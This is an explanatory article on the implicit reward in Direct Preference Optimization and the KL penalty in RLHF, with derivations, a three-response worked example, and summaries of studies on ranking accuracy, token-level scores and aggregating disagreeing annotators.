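# The implicit reward of fine-tuned language models and the limits of the KL constraint

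## What are the implicit reward and the KL constraint?

The implicit reward is a score for any response to any prompt, based on how likely a language model is to produce the response after fine-tuning compared with before. The score is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely. The KL constraint, used in the same kind of training, is a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model moves away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

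The implicit reward and the KL constraint both come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods behind ChatGPT and later assistants. RLHF adjusts a model using judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed that the optimisation problem at the centre of RLHF has an exact solution, which gives the best model for a given reward. The solution can also be used in reverse to find a reward for which a given model is the best one. This reward is called the implicit reward, and their training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is based on it.

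A language model generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy from which fine-tuning starts, and it stays frozen so that changes can be measured against it. It is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers.

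### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, labelled as the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. Originally people supplied the labels. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that strong language models now label most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods.

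A label says which response won and nothing about the margin. To get from labels to a numerical reward, one needs an assumption about where labels come from, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

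$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1^*}}{e^{r_1^*}+e^{r_2^*}} = \sigma\big(r_1^*-r_2^*\big)$$

Here $r_1^*$ and $r_2^*$ are the true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward gap is 0, each response is equally likely to be preferred. The better response is preferred about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2. The assumption therefore allows for disagreement and noise. It also needs them, because the size of the gap can only be inferred from how often the labels favor the worse response.

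The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. This means we cannot tell from preference data where zero lies on the reward scale, a fact that makes DPO possible.

The usual next step is to fit an *explicit reward model*, a separate network $r_\phi$ that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Lambert describes the common design: take a language model, and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a score. Training minimises

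$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. This is maximum likelihood: it picks the scores under which the recorded labels were most probable. Practitioners typically pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

### The objective: reward minus a price for moving

With a reward model in hand, the second stage of two-stage RLHF changes the policy so that its responses score well. The reward model is only an approximation, though, and a policy that chases its score without restraint tends to end up in strange places. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers. So the objective has two terms:

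$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The expected reward is the average score of responses that the policy itself generates, over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

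The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the tuned policy than under the reference model, with responses sampled from the tuned policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise.

Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. In the direction that RLHF uses, the divergence is large when the tuned policy often produces something the reference model almost never would. It is much smaller when the tuned policy merely stops producing something the reference model used to produce. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 regularise training with a penalty of this kind. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so they estimate the divergence by sampling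 responses from the policy under training and averaging the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. This is a penalty with no hard limit, though it is commonly called a "KL constraint". The policy can move any distance from the reference if it gains enough reward to offset the penalty.

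In two-stage RLHF, a reinforcement-learning algorithm optimizes this objective by repeatedly generating responses, scoring them, and shifting the policy slightly towards those that scored well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF needs four models in memory at once, which makes it resource-intensive and hard to tune. DPO needs only two models in memory.

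### Solving it exactly

If the policy could be any probability distribution, not just one that a neural network can represent, each prompt would be a separate problem that a few lines of algebra could solve. Lambert gives a long derivation. The steps below roughly follow the shorter one in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026).

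Fix a prompt. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Now write $r$ as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, which changes nothing, and gather the three logarithms into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

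This looks almost like a KL divergence. The trouble is the denominator, whose values over all responses need not add up to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Call the total $Z(x)$, the *partition function*, and divide by it:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Substituting $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$ for the denominator gives

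$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. That term is a divergence, so its minimum is zero, reached only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Hence $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy, and the maximum of the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The formula for $\pi^*$ reweights the reference model by multiplying its probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. A small $\beta$ amplifies the effect of reward differences, while a very large one leaves the reference model nearly unchanged. A response with probability zero under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

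The recipe is useless for computing anything with a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Xiao and colleagues make the same point. With only three possible responses, the calculation can be done on a pocket calculator.

### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives the highest probability to the response with the lowest reward. At $\beta=1$ the weights are $0.5\times e^0=0.5$, $0.3\times e^1\approx0.815$ and $0.2\times e^2\approx1.478$. Dividing each weight by their sum, $Z\approx2.793$, gives the optimal probabilities. At $\beta=0.5$ the exponents double, and $Z$ rises to about 13.64.

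| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Comparing the optimum with two other policies shows how the objective trades reward against KL divergence. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.70 and no KL penalty, so its value is 0.70. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2, but the KL is $\log(1/0.2)\approx1.61$ nats, so at $\beta=1$ its value is only 0.39. The optimum in the table has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, so its value is 1.03, which is $\log 2.793$, as derived. At $\beta=0.5$, always answering C has a value of about 1.20, well above the reference model's 0.70 but still below the new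 optimum's 1.31.

Response B's reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.70, but at $\beta=1$ its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29. Probabilities must add up to 1, and C gains so much that B loses a little. Responses with a reward above $\beta\log Z$, which is about 1.03 here, gain probability, and the rest lose some.

### Reading the solution in reverse

Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$, multiply by $\beta$ and rearrange:

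$$r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. We write it as $\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y)$, where the subscript is the policy it belongs to. Anyone who has the two models can compute it for any response without a reward model or labels. We still can't compute the term with $Z(x)$, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt.

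In the example at $\beta=1$, the log-ratios are $\log(0.18/0.5)$, $\log(0.29/0.3)$ and $\log(0.53/0.2)$, or about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 when computed from the unrounded probabilities. Each is 1.03 lower than the corresponding reward of 0, 1 or 2, and this offset is again $\beta\log Z$. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both exactly 1, the same as the gaps between the rewards. At $\beta=0.5$ the log-ratios are −2.61, −0.61 and 1.39, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. The policy is quite different and the offset has changed, but both gaps are still 1.

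Gaps are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Put the expression for $r$ into it, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ occurs once for each response with opposite signs and drops out:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The probability of a preference label now depends on policies alone. The last move of Rafailov and colleagues is to replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the network under training, $\pi_\theta$, and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

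$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The score $\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the implicit reward of the current network. The whole expression is the DPO loss, which differs from the explicit reward model's loss above only in using this score in place of $r_\phi$. This is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". For each pair of responses, the loss requires the log-probability of both responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so you can compute and save its log-probabilities before training. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training.

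At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2\approx0.69$. A training step then raises the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser. Lambert shows that the strength of this update is proportional to $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$, where $r_l$ and $r_w$ are the implicit rewards of the loser and the winner. This factor is 0.88 for a pair that the implicit rewards rank wrongly by 2, and 0.12 for a pair that they rank correctly by 2.

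C's reward is 1 higher than B's, so if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, C wins 73% of their comparisons and B wins 27%. Once the implicit reward gap reaches 1, each label favoring C raises the gap with weight 0.27, and each label favoring B lowers it with weight 0.73. These updates cancel, so the gap stops growing on average. The loss at that point is about 0.58, and it cannot reach zero because some labels favor C and others favor B.

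DPO spread quickly. Lambert traces its popularity to Zephyr-β, a chat model from October 2023, and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant.

### A score to check and a distance to check

In the idealised problem, the reward and the KL penalty together determine a single policy, and under suitable assumptions two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach it. For a model trained in practice, it is better to ask separately whether the implicit reward agrees with the preferences the labels were meant to express and whether the KL term has kept the policy close to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues also treat these as different research questions, one on how well implicit rewards generalise and another on the KL coefficient and the choice of reference model.

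Yamashita and colleagues show that any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, provided that it and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. This is as true of a badly trained model as of a good one, so it cannot be evidence that the implicit reward scores responses correctly.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines the KL divergence only together with the scale of the rewards, although Lambert writes that $\beta$ sets the divergence explicitly. In the three-response example, doubling all the rewards at $\beta=1$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and raises the KL from 0.32 to 0.92 nats. The DPO loss also contains no KL term, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a different survey with the same title, describes the constraint as implicitly present in DPO through the reference model. The loss contains log-ratios for the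 responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy itself would generate.

The two questions can have different answers in this example. Suppose the dataset compares only B with C, and training ends at a policy that gives A a probability of 0.98, B about 0.007 and C about 0.013. Its implicit reward gap between B and C is exactly 1, so its DPO loss is as low as the true optimum's. But it almost always gives the worst answer, and its KL is 0.60 nats, nearly twice the optimum's 0.32. Suppose instead that the reward model reverses the order, assigning 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. The exact optimum at $\beta=1$ then gives A 0.78, B 0.17 and C 0.04, and the average true reward drops from the reference model's 0.70 to 0.26. The policy's KL is only 0.19 nats, so by that measure it is closer to the reference model than the policy trained on the correct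 rewards.

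## What does the implicit reward measure?

The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model. It counts as a reward because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. This identity holds even if neither model was trained on preferences.

### Every fine-tuned model has one

Take any policy $\pi$ and put its own implicit reward into the formula for the optimal policy. The factor $\exp(\hat r_\pi/\beta)$ is just the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference probability cancels:

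$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y)/\beta\big)=\pi(y\mid x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

The weights already add up to 1, and the optimal policy for $\hat r_\pi$ is $\pi$ itself. The identity requires that a model and its fine-tuned version can produce the same set of responses. They can, because a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, unless a sampling rule cuts off the unlikely tokens.

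This argument does not involve preferences. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) applied it to Vicuna, a chat model trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. They call the log-ratio a "behavior delta" and tested whether it could be moved from one model to another. At each token, they took the log-probabilities of a large untuned model, added the log-ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version, and sampled from the result. In their illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model names a city, but the wrong one. The large untuned model has the right facts but may give his year of birth instead. The combination gives the right city. The method closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models, averaged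 over three model families on everyday dialogue prompts and harder factual questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

An appendix to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites the same identity to argue that models trained by imitation or by DPO have implicitly learned the reward function embedded in their dataset. The identity doesn't support that claim, because it also holds for a model trained on randomly shuffled labels.

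The sign of the score is also easy to misread. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the average implicit reward over responses from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\pi(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

which is negative whenever the two models differ. Over the tuned model's own responses the average is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive. For the optimum at $\beta=1$ in the three-response example, the averages are −0.33 and 0.32. A tuned model therefore always scores its own responses above the reference model's on average, even if training made it worse.

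This explains why the probability of the winning responses often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled people who used the method. A common recipe first trains the reference model to imitate the winners, so the winners are roughly samples from the reference model, and their average implicit reward has to fall as the policy moves. Rafailov and colleagues checked this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. With the imitation step, the implicit rewards of winners and losers both fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the average showed little trend and the winners' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

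### What the score leaves open

Preference data don't determine the reward's zero point for any prompt, and an appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that shifting it doesn't change the optimal policy. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the companion theorem: every family of rewards that differ only by such shifts has a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The first equation in this section shows that this member is the one shifted so that $Z(x)=1$.

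That shift is different for each prompt, so scores can't be compared across prompts. Suppose two prompts each have a good response with a true reward of 2 and a bad one with a true reward of 0, and $\beta=1$. The reference model gives the good response 90% of the time on the first prompt and 10% on the second. At the optimum, the good response has an implicit reward of 0.09 on the first prompt and 1.51 on the second. The two responses are equally good, but fine-tuning raised the probability of the second one much more. Filtering a dataset by keeping only responses above a fixed implicit reward will therefore tend to discard good answers to prompts that the reference model already handled well.

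The two models don't determine $\beta$ either, since rescaling the reward can make up for any change in it. If the log-ratios of two responses differ by 2 nats, their rewards differ by 2 at $\beta=1$, and Bradley–Terry predicts that 88% of labels favor the higher-reward response. At $\beta=0.1$ the same two models give a reward gap of 0.2 and a prediction of 55%. For a model trained with DPO, the natural choice is the $\beta$ used in training, since the loss matched the gaps to the labels at that value. A model trained by imitation has no such value, and Mitchell and colleagues in effect set $\beta$ to 1. The order of the responses to a prompt is the same for every positive $\beta$, but the size of the gaps matters when training a new policy on the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that two rewards can agree on the ranking of every pair and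 still lead to different policies.

Changing the reference model can even change how the implicit reward ranks responses. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}'$ replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, every score changes by $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}')$, which differs from one response to another. In the three-response example, the optimum at $\beta=1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With the original reference model, the implicit rewards correctly rank C first and A last. With a reference model that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the implicit rewards are 0.58, 0.38 and −0.28, which reverses the ranking. C is still the policy's most likely response, but its implicit reward is negative because the second reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does.

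The implicit reward can be defined without a reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ alone can represent every family of Bradley–Terry rewards. The matching objective replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. So the comparison with a starting model comes from the decision to penalise movement away from that model, not from the mathematics of preferences.

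### Two models with no common origin

The identity holds even if neither model was trained from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used this to compare two families of open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. They asked what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model through fine-tuning with a KL penalty. That reward describes how the two models differ, although no training run optimised it.

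Christian and colleagues gave both models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the probabilities of every token in the shared vocabulary as an answer. The raw log-ratio was nearly useless because most of the vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever answer with. If one model gives such a token a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the other $10^{-12}$, the log-ratio is 6.9, so meaningless tokens can rank highest. They therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that only tokens that at least one model might produce get a large score. To test this weighted score, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favor ten words about authority. The score identified the boosted words better than the alternatives they tried.

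Among about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a piece of formatting code. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

Explicit reward models show the same split, which is one reason to take this seriously. Across ten leading ones, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. But the weighted score is no longer strictly the implicit reward, and the Llama model is not the optimal policy for it. The score is also relative, like any log-ratio, so a high score for "Freedom" could mean that Llama strongly favors the word or that Gemma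 rarely uses it.

### A higher reward with a lower probability

People often describe preference training as making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The optimal policy needn't do that. Write its formula for the winner and the loser of a pair and divide one by the other. $Z(x)$ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

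The log-odds between two responses after tuning equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$.

Suppose the reference model makes the preferred response 100 times less likely than the other. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward gap is 0.3, so about 57% of labels favor the preferred response. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by $e^{0.3/0.1}=e^3\approx20$. Even with perfect training, the preferred response is still about 5 times less likely than the other, although its implicit reward is higher by exactly 0.3. To become more likely than the other, it would need a reward gap above $0.1\times\log 100\approx0.46$, which means about 61% of labels in its favor.

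A factor of 100 is a small difference in probability between whole responses. If each token multiplies a response's probability by $1/e$ on average, ten extra tokens make the response about 22,000 times less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, making up for those ten tokens takes a reward gap of 1.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often real models give the preferred response the higher probability. They call this *ranking accuracy*. It differs from *reward accuracy*, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, and which benchmarks of reward models report. In the example above, the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy and right for reward accuracy. (How well reward accuracy holds up on new pairs is a question about generalisation that the identity doesn't answer.)

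Most of the preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. They also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the winner. The identity then gives the ideal ranking of a pair from $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the reference model. The table shows the results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair. The ideal figures are medians over a range of values of $\beta$.

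| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Ranking accuracy, per-token average | Ideal, per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The figures below 50% are partly due to length, because preferred responses are usually longer and a longer text is less probable. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens brings every model slightly above chance. The gaps between the actual and ideal figures range from 19 to 59 percentage points.

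Those gaps probably overstate how badly training went. The ideal policy is calculated as if the model had been trained on these pairs, but the released models generally were not. The calculation also treats the recorded vote shares as the true proportions. When the few raters of a pair all agree, it treats the preference as almost certain, and the ideal policy reverses nearly any ranking in the reference model.

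The controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tracked individual training pairs. In the Pythia run they report in detail, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when the validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss had been falling steadily, mostly because the implicit reward gap widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

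The DPO loss on a pair can fall without changing how the model ranks the two responses. If the reference model's log-odds favor the loser by $c$ nats, the ranking becomes correct only once the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Suppose the reference model makes the loser 100 times as likely as the winner, so $c=\log100\approx4.6$, and $\beta=0.1$. The loss starts at 0.69 and has to reach 0.49, but at an implicit reward gap of 0.3 it is still 0.55. With $c=50$, which is ordinary for long responses, it would have to fall below 0.007.

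Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing correct rankings, and argue that ranking accuracy matters more than reward accuracy because people sample from the policy, not the ratio. The first point follows from the identity. Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum, though some critics hold that the two methods stop being equivalent when the optimum ranks a pair wrongly. The second point is weaker, because both responses in a pair usually have tiny probabilities, and which one is more probable is a poor guide to the text the model typically writes. In their own tests with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to a baseline's) rose together early in training. Later, when the weights had moved far from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

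The tuned model's log-probability combines the reward with the reference model's log-probability: $\beta\log\pi^*=r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\beta\log Z$. Searching for the most probable response therefore means searching for high reward plus a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did this on the Reddit summaries with beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. Keeping five improved win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. Keeping more made the summaries very long, and win rates dropped.

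### Scores for single tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. It would be useful if each term showed how good that token was, because preference labels cover whole responses and we would get a judgement of every token without collecting more labels.

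Rafailov and colleagues worked out what the terms mean when the policy is exactly optimal. They treat writing as a series of decisions, where the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action $a$ is the next token. The value $V^*(s)$ is the best that any policy can still achieve from that state, counting the KL penalty. If the reward comes only at the end, then before the end

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\mid s\big]$$

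where the average is over the reference model's ways of finishing the response. At the start this is $\beta\log Z(x)$, the familiar offset, and once the response is complete the value is zero. The score of a token is then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

with $s'$ the state after the token. In reinforcement learning this quantity is the *advantage*: how much choosing this action improves on what was to be expected in that state. Summed over the response, the values in the middle cancel and leave the total reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$.

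In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, suppose that A consists of the word "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes" and differ in their second word. The value at the start is 1.03. After "Yes" it rises to 1.52, because only the two better responses remain possible, so "Yes" has a score of 0.50. The second word of C then has a score of $2-1.52=0.48$, and the second word of B has a score of $1-1.52=-0.52$. The scores sum to 0.97 for C and −0.03 for B, which are the implicit rewards computed earlier. B's first word has a positive score and its second word a negative one, even though the reward is given only at the end of the response.

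Rafailov and colleagues give an example as evidence that trained models do something similar. They took a summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offered salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the entry-level job to a management one. The token scores of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the two errors. This evidence is qualitative, and they call for a larger study.

Preference labels constrain the scores of individual tokens even less than they constrain the score of the whole response. Suppose we add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward at every step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the response. This changes the total reward by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so the preferences and the optimal policy stay the same. A reward given entirely on the last token can therefore fit the labels as well as one spread over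 all the tokens, and the advantage is one of many token-level rewards that fit them.

A more practical problem arises if the training data compare only B with C. Both begin with "Yes", so the score of "Yes" cancels from the loss and training may leave it at any value. For the earlier policy that answers A 98% of the time, that score is $\log(0.02/0.5)\approx-3.2$, so the two better responses appear to begin with a serious mistake.

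*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this mismatch in mathematical reasoning, where developers use log-ratios as an easily obtained *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Training makes the sum of the log-ratios over a complete solution predict whether the final answer is right. Developers then use the model to score unfinished solutions, or *prefixes*, whose scores the training objective never constrained directly. Many ways of dividing the credit among the steps give the same total, including ones that reward formatting.

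Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but changes the training target. For every prefix of a solution, it pushes the average log-ratio per token above a margin if the final answer was right and below the negative of that margin if it was wrong. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in individual steps, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way had an F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, of 39.1. Training the summed log-ratio with DPO gave 27.8, and training it on right and wrong answers gave 25.4. The difference was much smaller for choosing the best of several complete solutions, where accuracy was 28.1% against 25.1% and 26.3%. One would expect these results if the log-ratio's total over a solution was reasonable but its division among tokens was not.

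Which tokens score highest can change even within one training run. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token scores during DPO training and found limited overlap between the highest-scoring fifth of tokens early in training and at the end. Scores varied most across checkpoints at positions where the reference model was unsure of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between that uncertainty and the variance. They consider the scores noisy mainly early in training, and use the changes in scores to weight tokens in the loss. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. The score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9, so the benefit depends on how responses are judged.

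### One reward for people who disagree

So far, the labels have come from a single true reward plus noise. When annotators want different things, no such reward exists, but minimizing the training loss still produces a single reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) derive that reward in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a model that can represent any reward.

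Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favor response $a$ over $b$. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each fitted reward $\hat u(a)$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

Each response's predicted wins match its actual wins. The left side increases with $\hat u(a)$, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against all the others. This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for explicit rewards with a small penalty on their size. DPO fits its implicit rewards with the same loss, so the same ranking follows if the policy can be any distribution and the loss has a minimum.

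Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 20% of the annotators have low incomes and would gain 10 units of benefit from hearing about it, while the other 80% would lose 1 unit because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant has an expected benefit of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the minority as noise around a shared opinion, so the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ in favor of leaving it out. A low $\beta$ amplifies this gap. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of mentioning the grant by $e^{-13.9}$, or about one in a million.

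More labels would not help, because every label would be the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units each. The expected benefit would then be −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for this reason no method can always recover the ranking by expected benefit from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree if the disagreement is of the same kind for every response, such as independent random errors with the same distribution. They can differ even when the majority favors the response with the higher expected benefit in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that expected benefit is always the better rule, since it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences. But under the Borda count, annotators can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

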